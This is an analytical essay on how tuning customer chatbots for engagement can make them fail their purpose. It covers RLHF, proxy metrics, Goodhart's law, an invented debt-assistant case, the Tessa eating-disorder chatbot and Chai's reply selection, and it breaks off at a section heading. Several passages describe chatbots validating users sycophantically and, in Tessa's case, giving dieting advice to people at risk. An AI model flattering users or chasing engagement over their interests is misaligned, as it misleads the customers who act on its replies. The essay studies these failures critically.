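# Chatbots Tuned for Engagement That Obey the Law but Fail Their Purpose

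## The people involved and the argument to be tested

A customer-facing chatbot is a program that lets the people a company or public body serves type questions in ordinary language and get answers. It is usually meant for a particular task, such as tracking an order, coaching a student through algebra or helping a borrower out of debt. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and generate replies by predicting what text is likely to come next. About half of American adults use chatbots and a quarter use them almost daily, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature.

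Companies that run chatbots can measure how long people talk, whether they come back and whether they click a button to approve a reply. Tuning a chatbot for engagement means adjusting it to raise these measures. A chatbot tuned this way might get better at holding attention and worse at its job, without lying or breaking the law. Some people in the industry share this worry. Askell and Carlsmith warn in *Claude's Constitution*, the AI company Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, that applications built to maximise engagement can fail their users' long-term interests.

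### Developer, deployer and customer

The developer is the company that trains the language model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer is the company or public body that uses such a model to offer its customers a chatbot with a stated purpose. The customer is the person who talks to the chatbot and may act on its answers. One firm can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

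AI companies use different words for the deployer, the business that builds on a model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, uses "developer". Anthropic uses "operator".

Each party sees only part of the arrangement. The developer trains a general model and knows nothing about a particular lender's borrowers, while the deployer knows its borrowers but did not do the original training. The customer usually sees only the conversation. OpenAI notes that customers may not know about the deployer's instructions and may have different goals from the deployer.

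Developers give deployers wide latitude. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, the deployer's instructions second and the customer's third, and it gives deployers this latitude on the theory that firms that restrict their customers too tightly will lose out to competitors. Askell and Carlsmith similarly want the model to respect a deployer's reasonable product decisions without asking for a justification, but they also want it to avoid flattery and not to encourage heavy use that is against the customer's interest. These documents change, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 18, 2026 revision of the Model Spec that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

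### How a deployer shapes a chatbot

The cheapest tool is a set of written instructions, which the deployer places before the conversation and the customer normally never sees. In one of OpenAI's examples, a deployer tells an algebra tutor to give hints and never the full solution, and the tutor should follow that instruction even when the student demands the answer. In another, a shop tells its assistant to steer questions about competitors back to the shop's own products. Deployers can therefore use instructions to help a student learn, even if that frustrates the student, or to serve their own interests, and nothing about the tool favours either use.

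Changes to a chatbot's instructions also take effect quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company rewrote ChatGPT's instructions late on a Sunday night as a first remedy after a GPT-4o update had made the chatbot too eager to please.

Further training changes the model itself. The deployer collects examples of the replies it wants and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar replies more likely. Alternatively, the deployer can have the chatbot draft several answers to the same question and a scoring program rate them, so that the customer sees only the top-rated one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this best-of-N sampling and stresses that it does not modify the model. If the deployer then trains the model on the top-rated replies, the method becomes rejection sampling, and the model picks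 up the preferences built into the scoring program. Successful versions have drafted 10 to 30 or more candidates for each prompt.

In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. OpenAI runs such tests on a small share of ChatGPT users before a launch, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The test doesn't change either version, but it helps the company decide which one everybody gets. A deployer that runs many tests and keeps the winner each time will gradually move its chatbot towards whatever the tests measure, even if nobody in the company wrote that down as a goal.

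### Training on human approval

After its initial training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives one such model the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model adds the right name, then continues with scraps of unrelated web text. A model that has also been through the later stages of training gives the name and the dates of both terms, then stops.

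Much of that difference comes from a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard method, the developer first trains the chatbot on well-written questions and answers. The developer then collects people's judgments about which replies are better and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the developer has the chatbot write many replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

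The judgments are comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that became the model for later work, paid labelers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A single ranking of nine replies yields 36 comparisons.

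The reward model is usually a language model altered to put out a single number in place of text. Training pushes the number for the preferred reply above the number for the rejected one. In the most common version, the predicted chance that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap d between their scores:

chance of preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two replies have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. With a gap of one, the higher-scoring reply has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of two, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so a score has no meaning by itself. People like the original judges would probably pick a high-scoring reply over the alternatives. The score doesn't measure whether the reply would do them any good, which the judges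 may or may not have had in mind.

When the developer trains the chatbot against these scores, it adds a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Lambert shows that if this training worked perfectly, each reply's final probability would be its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model can give only two replies to a question, a flattering one that it chooses 20% of the time and a plain one that it chooses 80% of the time, and the flattering reply scores one point higher. Flattery would rise to about 65% of replies with β at 0.5, and to about 93% with β at 0.25. A small but consistent advantage in score can therefore turn an occasional reply into the usual one. If the plain reply scored one point higher instead, its odds would increase by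 the same factor.

So a great deal depends on whose approval a chatbot is trained to win, and on what else the training rewards. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the reward as human judgment or a learned stand-in for it. Those judgments can come from paid labelers or from customers. A company can use customers' thumbs-up clicks, or train a model to predict which replies bring people back. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its Model Spec alongside whether users like an answer, and says that the weights given to these signals shape the model's behavior.

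### An invented case: the lender's assistant

In this invented case, a lender gives its borrowers an assistant meant to get them onto a repayment plan they can keep up. It takes months to find out whether a plan is workable, so the product team tunes the assistant on two numbers it can get sooner: how many borrowers return each week and how often they click thumbs-up. The team chose these numbers in good faith, since the assistant cannot help a borrower who never comes back, and a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong. The assistant identifies itself as an AI, states nothing false, and adds the words "not financial advice" when money decisions come up.

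A borrower with $8,000 of credit card debt at 24% interest mentions that a friend is opening a café. The borrower has $5,000 in savings and wants to put all of it into the business.

If the card balance stays at $8,000 for a year, the interest comes to about $1,920. If the borrower uses $5,000 in savings to cut the balance to $3,000, the interest falls to about $720, a saving of $1,200, or 24% of $5,000. (This assumes that the borrower pays the interest each month and charges nothing new to the card. If unpaid interest compounded monthly, the saving would be nearer $1,340.) To match that, the café would have to turn $5,000 into $6,200 within a year, and a new café's profits, unlike the saving on the card, are uncertain. The $1,200 is useful for comparison but doesn't settle the decision, because the café may still flourish and a borrower who empties a savings account has nothing left for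 an emergency.

The assistant might send this:

> What a generous plan! Backing a friend takes courage, and it makes sense that you want to be part of something you believe in. I'm an AI, and this is not financial advice. I hope you'll come back next week and tell me how the café is getting on.

Or it might send this:

> I'm an AI, and I can't tell whether the café will make money. I haven't seen its accounts, and I don't know what your friend is offering in return or how you would manage if your income dropped. Putting $5,000 towards your card would save you about $1,200 in interest over a year. Could you ask to see the accounts, or talk to a debt adviser, before you decide? This is not financial advice.

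Neither reply contains a false statement, and both carry the same disclosures. The friendly one offers validation by telling the borrower the decision is reasonable. Such praise is usually called sycophancy when a chatbot gives it to please the user rather than because the facts warrant it. A compliance officer reading the reply line by line would find no sentence to strike out, because the fault is that the reply never mentions the debt, which is the reason the assistant exists.

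The more careful reply is openly uncertain about the café and definite about the card, where the sum is simple. It also keeps the $5,000 available for a repayment plan. It might irritate a borrower who was hoping for encouragement, or the borrower might remember it with gratitude a year later. Any irritation would show up in the product team's two numbers within the week, but the gratitude would come too late to affect them.

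### The argument in five premises

The general worry behind the case has five premises.

1. The purpose is hard to measure, so engagement stands in for it.
2. Tuning shifts a chatbot's replies towards whatever raises engagement.
3. Validation raises engagement more than challenge or admitted doubt does.
4. The law forbids particular acts and does not require a deployer to serve the chatbot's purpose.
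5. Customers act on the replies and bear the loss.

If all five hold, a chatbot can obey the law, score well on its deployer's measures and still leave customers worse off than if it had done its job. This can happen even if nobody who builds or deploys the chatbot intends harm. JCOTS makes the same point about chatbot design, though its subject is emotional harm, not household finance.

Each premise is disputed. A lender does eventually learn who repaid, so one can object that the purpose is slow but not especially hard to measure, and that a more patient lender would not need a stand-in. The penalty for moving away from the starting model, along with rewards for accuracy and safety, might keep the replies roughly the same. Borrowers might tire of praise and return to the assistant that saved them $1,200. General duties of fair dealing might cover conduct that no specific rule addresses.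 The borrower might have decided on the café before consulting the chatbot, or might ignore chatbots on questions of money. A lender also loses money when its borrowers default, so it has its own reasons to fix the problem.

These objections would not all weaken the argument equally. If the law did require deployers to serve the assistant's purpose, customers could still lose money, but the lender would be breaking a rule and a regulator could act. If borrowers preferred candour, tuning for engagement would make the assistant more candid, and the lender should do more of it. The claim about validation therefore matters more to the argument than its place in the middle of the list suggests.

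A single well-documented case would show that a chatbot can fail its purpose in this way. Showing that chatbots tuned for engagement usually do so would require knowing how often each premise holds, for which kinds of job, and how large the losses are. People on both sides confuse these two claims. JCOTS distinguishes them, treating engagement-maximising design as a policy concern while acknowledging that there is still little evidence of population-level causal links between chatbot design and the emotional harms it studies.

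## Intended purpose, engagement and drift

### What the chatbot is for

To judge whether the lender's assistant failed the borrower with the café plan, we need to know what the lender deployed it to do. A chatbot's intended purpose is the result it is meant to achieve for the customer or the business, such as getting borrowers onto a repayment plan they can keep up. "Talking to borrowers about money" is not a purpose in this sense, because an assistant could do that for years without getting anyone out of debt.

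The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, precisely defines a system's intended purpose. Under point 12 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, it is the use the provider has in mind, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence for that use is the provider's instructions, technical documentation and any "promotional or sales materials and statements". The updated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that later amendments didn't change this wording. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so an assistant meant to get people onto repayment plans performs badly if it gets nobody onto one, even if it is fluent and popular.

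Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A lender that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own brand can therefore be a provider as well as a deployer, and its advertisements help determine the assistant's intended purpose. Intended purpose is harder to establish for the developer of the underlying model. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, points out that the concept is typical of product-safety law and fits general-purpose systems poorly. Unlike a lift, a general language model has no specific purpose until somebody gives it one.

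The purpose that a company states to customers may differ from the one that earns it money. If the lender in the invented case also issued the credit card, it would earn the $1,920 a year that the borrower pays in interest and lose the $1,200 that the borrower could save. The two purposes align if the borrower is heading for default. They are usually closer in retail. Max Magni, chief customer and digital officer of the department-store chain Macy's, told a trade conference that its shopping assistant gives customers "what they need and what they want", according to Customer Experience Dive. The company reported the result as revenue per visit.

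### Measuring engagement

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, set out several engagement measures for Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In words, they come to this:

- mean conversation length = messages that users send / number of conversations
- day-30 retention = users who come back on the 30th day after their first conversation / all users who had a first conversation
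- retry rate = replies that users ask the chatbot to redo at least once / all replies

Chai also asks for star ratings on 5% of replies and calculates the share of ratings at or above a chosen number of stars. The two-button equivalent is the thumbs-up rate:

- thumbs-up rate = thumbs-up clicks / all thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks

The meaning of these fractions depends heavily on who they leave out. If customers rate 400 replies out of 20,000 and approve 320 of them, the thumbs-up rate is 80%, but it covers only 2% of replies. Mean conversation length leaves out customers who never return, so it rises when an assistant drives away people with short questions. The retry rate is also hard to interpret, because borrowers may ask for a new reply either because the first was wrong or because it was right and they did not like it.

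Irvine and colleagues write that companies most want to raise retention, but that it is slow and expensive to measure. A group of users has to keep using the same chatbot for the full thirty days. A company in a hurry can use one proxy to decide which chatbots to test on another, by comparing conversation lengths within hours and then checking retention only for the chatbots with the longest conversations.

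Irvine and colleagues explicitly limit their work to social chatbots, whose goal they take to be engaging and entertaining people. A long conversation on an app like Chai is reasonable evidence that the chatbot is doing its job, but for a task assistant it can be evidence of failure. Suppose three borrowers send a lender's assistant 2, 3 and 13 messages, the third because the assistant keeps misunderstanding a question about a missed payment. The mean, used here as the measure of engagement, is 6. If the lender fixes the misunderstanding and the third borrower needs only 4 messages, the mean falls by half, to 3.

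Satisfaction, resolution and welfare are also distinct. Satisfaction is how the customer feels about the exchange, which companies usually measure by survey. Resolution means the customer's problem is solved. Welfare is whether the customer ends up better off, by standards they would accept on reflection. The borrower with $5,000 in savings might chat for half an hour about the café and give the conversation five stars. If they asked how to transfer money to a friend, the assistant might resolve that too. A year later, they could still be $1,200 worse off than if they had used the savings to pay down the card.

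### A proxy that works by keeping people away from staff

Customer-service departments often judge a chatbot by its containment rate:

- containment rate = contacts that never reach a human / all contacts

This number is attractive because it converts easily into money. In *Why AI Trained to Say "No" Is Failing Your Customers* (Willing, 2026), Steve Blood of the contact-centre software company Five9 gives a calculation that he says executives find persuasive. At €5 an inquiry, keeping 100,000 inquiries a week away from staff saves €500,000 a week, or €26 million a year. Five9 sponsored the article and has its own products to sell, but readers can check Blood's criticism against the formula. A customer who gives up counts as contained. So does a customer who closes the chat and phones instead, if the website team and the call centre keep separate records.

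Suppose 1,000 borrowers contact the lender's assistant and 800 never reach a person through the chat. If the assistant solves the problem for 500 of those 800, and the other 300 give up or phone later, the containment rate is 80% but the assistant has solved half of the problems. Blood draws the same distinction between resolving 70% of interactions to the customer's satisfaction and deflecting 70% of calls. He accepts that high containment can be good service when the inquiries are simple enough for people to handle themselves.

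Containment and conversation length can mislead a deployer in opposite directions. An assistant can lengthen its conversations by keeping people who are ready to leave, and it can improve its containment rate by wearing people out, which is roughly what bank customers mean when they complain of being trapped with a chatbot. Measuring containment can also penalize honest advice. The careful reply in the café case suggested talking to a debt adviser, which would count as a containment failure if the adviser worked for the lender and the borrower took the suggestion.

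### Why a proxy parts from its target

People who worry about such measures usually cite Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, all of which could affect the lender.

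The simplest is regressional. A proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for noise. Borrowers may return because the assistant helps them or because they have a bill due that week. If benefit and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a version of the assistant that scores two points above average on return visits will typically be only one point above average on benefit, which is still a gain but a smaller one than the lender thinks.

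In the extremal variant, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at unusual values of the measure. Borrowers who check in once a week may be keeping up with their plans better than those who never check in, but someone who checks in thirty times a day may be in serious trouble.

Causal failures arise when two things are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbots. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and a developer who selects replies by its scores gets longer answers that are no better. If the lender's most determined borrowers are also its most frequent visitors, it could make the same mistake by nagging the others to visit, which would not make them more determined.

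Finally, other people can influence the measure for their own reasons, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial. They cite the possibly apocryphal story that a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Similarly, a manager at the lender whose bonus depends on weekly visits might move the balance display into the chat, so that borrowers have to open the assistant to see what they owe.

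Optimising a proxy need not do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form. They write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and examine how the goal changes as the proxy takes ever higher values. When both parts follow bell curves and the goal has the larger variance, the goal keeps rising. If its variance is four times that of the discrepancy and the two are unrelated, each extra point on the proxy eventually corresponds to about 0.8 of an extra point on the goal. The proxy stops being informative about differences among the very top scorers, but the lender could accept that.

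Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and large discrepancies occur together with small values of the goal. A very high proxy score then almost always comes from the discrepancy, and the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises.

Debt advice could plausibly resemble the bad case. A repayment plan can do only so much good, since the best outcome is getting out of debt on time, whereas a lonely or anxious borrower can send a nearly unlimited number of messages. This is a guess about how the data are distributed, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how often real measures behave this way.

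### Rewarding what can be measured

Economists reached a related result by asking how to pay people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, and that a fixed wage would be better. The paper shows under what conditions the opponents are right to prefer a fixed wage.

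Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition concerns a builder remodelling a home. The homeowner can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour of work takes the builder the same effort on any task, that the builder will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee, and that the job is worthless to the homeowner if the builder entirely neglects the unmeasured part. Under these assumptions, any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on punctuality pay better than an hour spent on detail. The builder then spends every hour on punctuality, and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

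The lender's product team is in much the same position as the builder. Its hours are limited, so the more time it spends raising weekly visits, the less it has for checking whether borrowers can afford their plans. The comparison fits the team better than the chatbot, which doesn't get tired. If the lender pays the team by weekly visits alone, it should expect the checking to suffer.

The result holds only if the tasks compete for attention. When work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should reward the measured task more strongly. This partly applies to the lender, because a borrower has to open the assistant before it can help. The lender is also better placed than the homeowner because it eventually learns who repaid.

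### The lender's assistant in numbers

A company can misjudge what its users want even if it only wants to make them happy and no employee is chasing a bonus. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes such a company and attributes the difficulty to the users, whose behavior may not show what they want. It compares the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

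In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The user continues whenever the last item appealed to the impulsive side; otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stay. The considered side also decides whether to visit at all, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones.

Their model describes feeds of posts and videos, but it carries over to a chatbot if each item is one exchange of messages. Let v be the average value of a useful exchange to the borrower, and W the value of whatever the borrower could have done with the same time. After each exchange there is a chance q that the borrower still has something to gain from another. Once nothing is left to gain, there is a chance p at each step that the impulsive side carries on anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". Then:

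expected exchanges = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the useful part of the visit and the second covers the part that runs on too long. If the net benefit would be negative, the considered side chooses not to visit and both quantities are zero.

In this example, W is 1, so benefit is measured in units of the time one exchange takes. The lender's original assistant has v = 3, q = 0.75 and p = 0. A visit lasts four exchanges on average, and each gives a benefit of 3 and takes 1 unit of time, so the average net benefit of a visit is 8. The lender then tries some redesigns. These numbers are invented, and the formulas give the last two columns.

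| Version of the assistant | v | q | p | Expected exchanges | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Helps with a budget as well | 3 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Ends each reply with a friendly question | 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| Gives the same help in smaller pieces | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| As moreish as borrowers will tolerate | 3 | 0.75 | 8/9 | 12 | 0 |

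The budgeting help, the friendly questions and the smaller pieces each double the length of a visit, so the lender could not tell them apart in an A/B test that compares conversation lengths. Yet one doubles the benefit to the borrower and the other two halve it. A lender that wanted only the longest visits would choose the last version, which leaves borrowers no better off than if they had not visited. If the chatbot pushed engagement any further, borrowers would quit, so the lender would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

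Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging design can be worse for users than the best one only if it is more moreish, or if it takes longer while giving less value at each step, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one. They also prove that if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximising engagement gives users nearly as much benefit as they could get. Engagement would be a decent guide for a company that could establish that its product was like this. One way to check, they suggest, is to survey users after their visits and see whether the longer visits were the better ones.

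The model probably understates the danger in the café case. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can judge accurately what a typical visit is worth to them, so on average they can do no worse than waste their time and learn to stay away. A borrower who puts $5,000 into a café after a little encouragement could lose the money as well as time, and might not realize it for a year.

### What counts as drift

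Drift is a lasting change that makes a chatbot serve its intended purpose less well while it still appears to work. In the AI Act's terms, it would be a lasting and unnoticed fall in performance. A chatbot has drifted only if it once served its purpose better. If a debt assistant has praised every spending plan since its first day, its deployer built the wrong thing, but the assistant has not drifted.

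Unlike drift, a malfunction is visible. If the assistant stops responding or fills the screen with gibberish, customers complain and engineers fix it. Misuse also differs from drift, because it starts with the customer. The AI Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could have expected. A borrower who gets the debt assistant to write a wedding speech might be an example, but this doesn't make the assistant worse at helping with debt.

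Factual error is easier to confuse with drift. An assistant that gives the card's interest rate as 14% when it is 24% has made a mistake, perhaps a costly one, but it hasn't drifted if it has made such mistakes at the same rate since launch. The flattering reply about the café contained no factual error. Errors count as drift when some change makes them more common for months and nobody notices.

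Tuning for engagement is one cause of drift, and companies have run experiments on how much it can change a chatbot's behavior. Drift has at least three other causes, none of which requires the deployer to tune anything.

A supplier can change the model or the software around it. The lender may have spent weeks getting its instructions to work with one model before the supplier replaces it with another that follows them differently.

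Memory can have a similar effect on a single customer. A chatbot with memory adds notes from earlier conversations to the text it uses to generate replies. Suppose a borrower reacts badly to a warning about overspending, and the assistant stores a note that this borrower prefers encouragement. Every later conversation starts with that note. The assistant could become steadily less useful to this borrower while working as designed for everyone else, and the lender's averages across customers would barely change.

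Customers can also start using the chatbot for company. A borrower who lives alone might get into the habit of telling the debt assistant about their day. This might do the borrower good, and an app such as Chai is meant to be used this way. Only the borrower's use has changed at this point, so it is closer to misuse than to drift. It becomes drift if the lender mistakes the longer conversations for success and adjusts the assistant to encourage them, or if the assistant's memory fills up with small talk and it stops bringing up the repayment plan.

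### Tessa

The best-documented example of a supplier's change involves Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered to people at risk of an eating disorder. Psychologists had built it to give only prewritten replies because they thought AI was not ready for these users. Their 2021 study found that a chatbot could reduce women's concerns about weight and body shape, and possibly the onset of eating disorders, according to a WIRED report republished by the Houston Herald.

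In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, carried out what its founder called a "systems upgrade", which included a question-and-answer feature that could generate new replies. In WYSU's public-radio report *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the founder says that NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive says that the charity never heard of it and would not have approved it.

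In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was preparing to close its telephone helpline and was promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa down within 24 hours of receiving screenshots of the conversation.

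Those replies fit the definition of drift fairly well. Cass had made a lasting change, Tessa was still answering politely and fluently, and its advice worked against its purpose of preventing eating disorders. The problem was not simply factual error. Maxwell remarked that the same advice might sound harmless to most people, and it could pass as normal service on an ordinary dieting app.

An earlier complaint is a less clear example of drift. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over chips. Cass's founder said that those replies were prewritten and had nothing to do with the new feature, but a psychologist who had led the original team denied that the team wrote them. The replies were a design fault if they were in Tessa from the start, but if somebody added them later, they were drift that the new feature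 didn't cause.

The reports don't give the number of Tessa's conversations that went wrong, so they cannot show how much worse it had become overall. They also contain no sign that Cass was tuning it for engagement. Tessa is therefore evidence that a chatbot can stop serving its purpose without its deployer noticing, but whether engagement played a part is unknown.

### A tutor that hands out answers

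OpenAI's example of an algebra tutor that should only give hints is a harder test. Suppose that after an update, the tutor starts giving full solutions when students press for them. The solutions are correct, and the students finish their homework and click thumbs-up. If the deployer wanted students to learn algebra, the tutor has drifted from its purpose.

On engagement measures, this tutor's approval would probably rise and its retention might too, but its conversations would get shorter, because a full solution takes one message and a series of hints takes several. Even a measure of resolution would mislead the deployer, since it would count a problem as resolved whenever a student left with the answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a human precedent, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing students the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance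 rating.

Whether the tutor's behaviour counts as drift depends on how it came to give out solutions. If the deployer never told it to hold them back, the design was poor from the beginning. If one student gets the solutions by pretending to be a teacher, that is misuse. The deployer can call the behaviour drift only if it knows what it asked for and what the tutor used to do, which is a good reason to keep records of both.

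### Who uses Ask Macy's?

Ask Macy's, the assistant Magni was describing, runs on Google's Gemini model and launched in March 2026. During the trial period, customers who used it generated 4.75 times as much revenue per visit as those who did not. Munis (2026), in *Macy’s just launched an AI-powered shopping assistant*, reported this as nearly 400% more spending. Two lawyers, Loring and Ramsden (2026), cited the figure in *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* as evidence of an "engagement-optimization dynamic".

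It is weak evidence for that, mainly because customers choose whether to use the assistant. Magni told reporters that its users may be primed to spend more because they are looking for something specific, such as an outfit for an event, while other visitors are only browsing. That could account for the entire gap. For example, if only people with a specific item in mind bought anything, each spent $100, and they made up 38% of the assistant's users and 8% of other visitors, revenue per visit would be $38 among users and $8 among the rest. Users would bring in exactly 4.75 times as much per visit, even if the assistant had no effect on anybody.

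Macy's may have been able to measure the assistant's effect more reliably. It opened the assistant to half of its site traffic before extending it to everyone, according to PYMNTS's *Macy's AI Closes the Sale Before Shoppers Walk Away*. If the company chose that half at random, it could compare all visitors who had access to the assistant, including those who didn't use it, with all visitors who did not have access. If 5% of the visitors with access tried the assistant, would otherwise have spent the same as everyone else, and spent 4.75 times as much because of it, average revenue per visit would be about 19% higher in that group. If the assistant merely attracted people who were going to buy anyway, average revenue per visit would be about the same in both groups.

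Later retail figures have the same weakness. Fortune (2026) reported that shoppers who use the Macy's try-on feature, which starts with uploading a photo of themselves, spend almost five times more per session than those who don't. *Williams-Sonoma AI assistants drive customer engagement — and conversions* (Doerer, 2026) reports that users of the homeware retailer's AI assistant, Olive, buy at three times the rate of non-users.

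The Macy's figure is not evidence of drift, because it shows no earlier, better state and measures sales, which are a shop assistant's purpose. Magni's account of how the company adjusted the assistant's tone is more informative. When Magni asked for T-shirts for a ten-year-old, an early version coldly produced a list. A later version said that children that age can have fun with colour and asked whether to look for something brighter or more muted. That question would probably lengthen the conversation, but it might also help find the child a better T-shirt. A count of messages would not show whether Macy's had made the assistant more useful or more moreish, in the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues.

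### If customers return and the company profits

Return visits are only a partial test of whether a chatbot serves its purpose, despite the objection that people go back to what helps them. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the considered side decides whether to visit, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session, which the impulsive side may have controlled. But the considered side will return whenever a visit is better than nothing. In the lender's table, borrowers would keep returning to the version with friendly questions for a net benefit of 4, when the lender could have offered them 16.

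For some jobs, users return more often when the assistant has helped them less. A borrower who sets up a good plan on the first day and pays by direct debit has no reason to open the assistant on day 30, and so counts as a loss in the retention figures, while a borrower who is still struggling comes back. Borrowers are also less able to judge whether the assistant serves them well than regular shoppers are to judge a shop, because they may deal with a debt problem only once.

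A profitable chatbot can still have drifted from its intended purpose. The other objection, that companies deploy chatbots to make money, would be correct if profit were the intended purpose. But the AI Act defines that purpose by what the provider says in its instructions and sales materials, so a lender that advertises help with getting out of debt cannot later claim that the purpose was interest income. Profit may also be a poor guide to the lender's own interests, because an assistant that keeps balances high will look profitable until some of the borrowers default.

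The objection does succeed against some chatbots. If a shop openly offers an assistant to sell clothes, the assistant has not drifted when it sells more of them, and anyone who dislikes the result is objecting to the purpose itself. Companies can also protect themselves by describing the purpose vaguely. Bertuzzi reports that some providers of general-purpose systems were already trying to limit their regulatory exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies. A lender could instead promise only "support with your finances", which would cover both the friendly reply about the café and the careful one.

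## How tuning for engagement changes what a chatbot says

The argument's second premise is that tuning shifts a chatbot's replies towards whatever raises engagement. Companies have repeatedly shown that they can tune a chatbot so that people use it more. It is harder to show whether the tuned chatbot does its job worse, partly because the most detailed production data come from chatbots whose job is to entertain.

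### Picking the reply that keeps people talking

Chai published the clearest demonstration in 2023. Its chatbot ran on GPT-J, a small open model that the company had fine-tuned on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Chai also had logs of 50 million conversation fragments, each ending with a chatbot reply and a record of what the user did next. Irvine and colleagues turned these records into labels without paying anyone to judge the replies. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging only if the user answered it.

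They trained a reward model on these labels to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the user saw the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling (here N is 4), left the chatbot itself unchanged.

With 12 million labelled replies, conversations became about 51% longer. Each tenfold increase in the data added roughly 11 percentage points to the gain. The paper's abstract says "up to 70%", but the largest gain in its results is 54%, for a version that also used a different underlying chatbot. A separate thirty-day trial compared three smaller reward models with having none:

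| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Chai usually screens models by conversation length, which would have eliminated the second reward model, even though its effect on retention was about twice the first one's (each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points). A company that tunes for engagement still has to choose which kind of engagement it wants, and if it relies on a quick measure, it can choose the wrong kind even by its own standards.

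Chai measured what users did but not what the chatbot said to them. Still, choosing the best of four drafts can change the replies only so much. If each draft has a 5% chance of being flattering, at least one of the four will be flattering about 19% of the time, so even a reward model that always picked flattery could not make more than about 19% of replies flattering. Training the chatbot on the chosen replies removes this limit, because each round starts with the chatbot produced by the last one.

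### Fifteen generations at Meta

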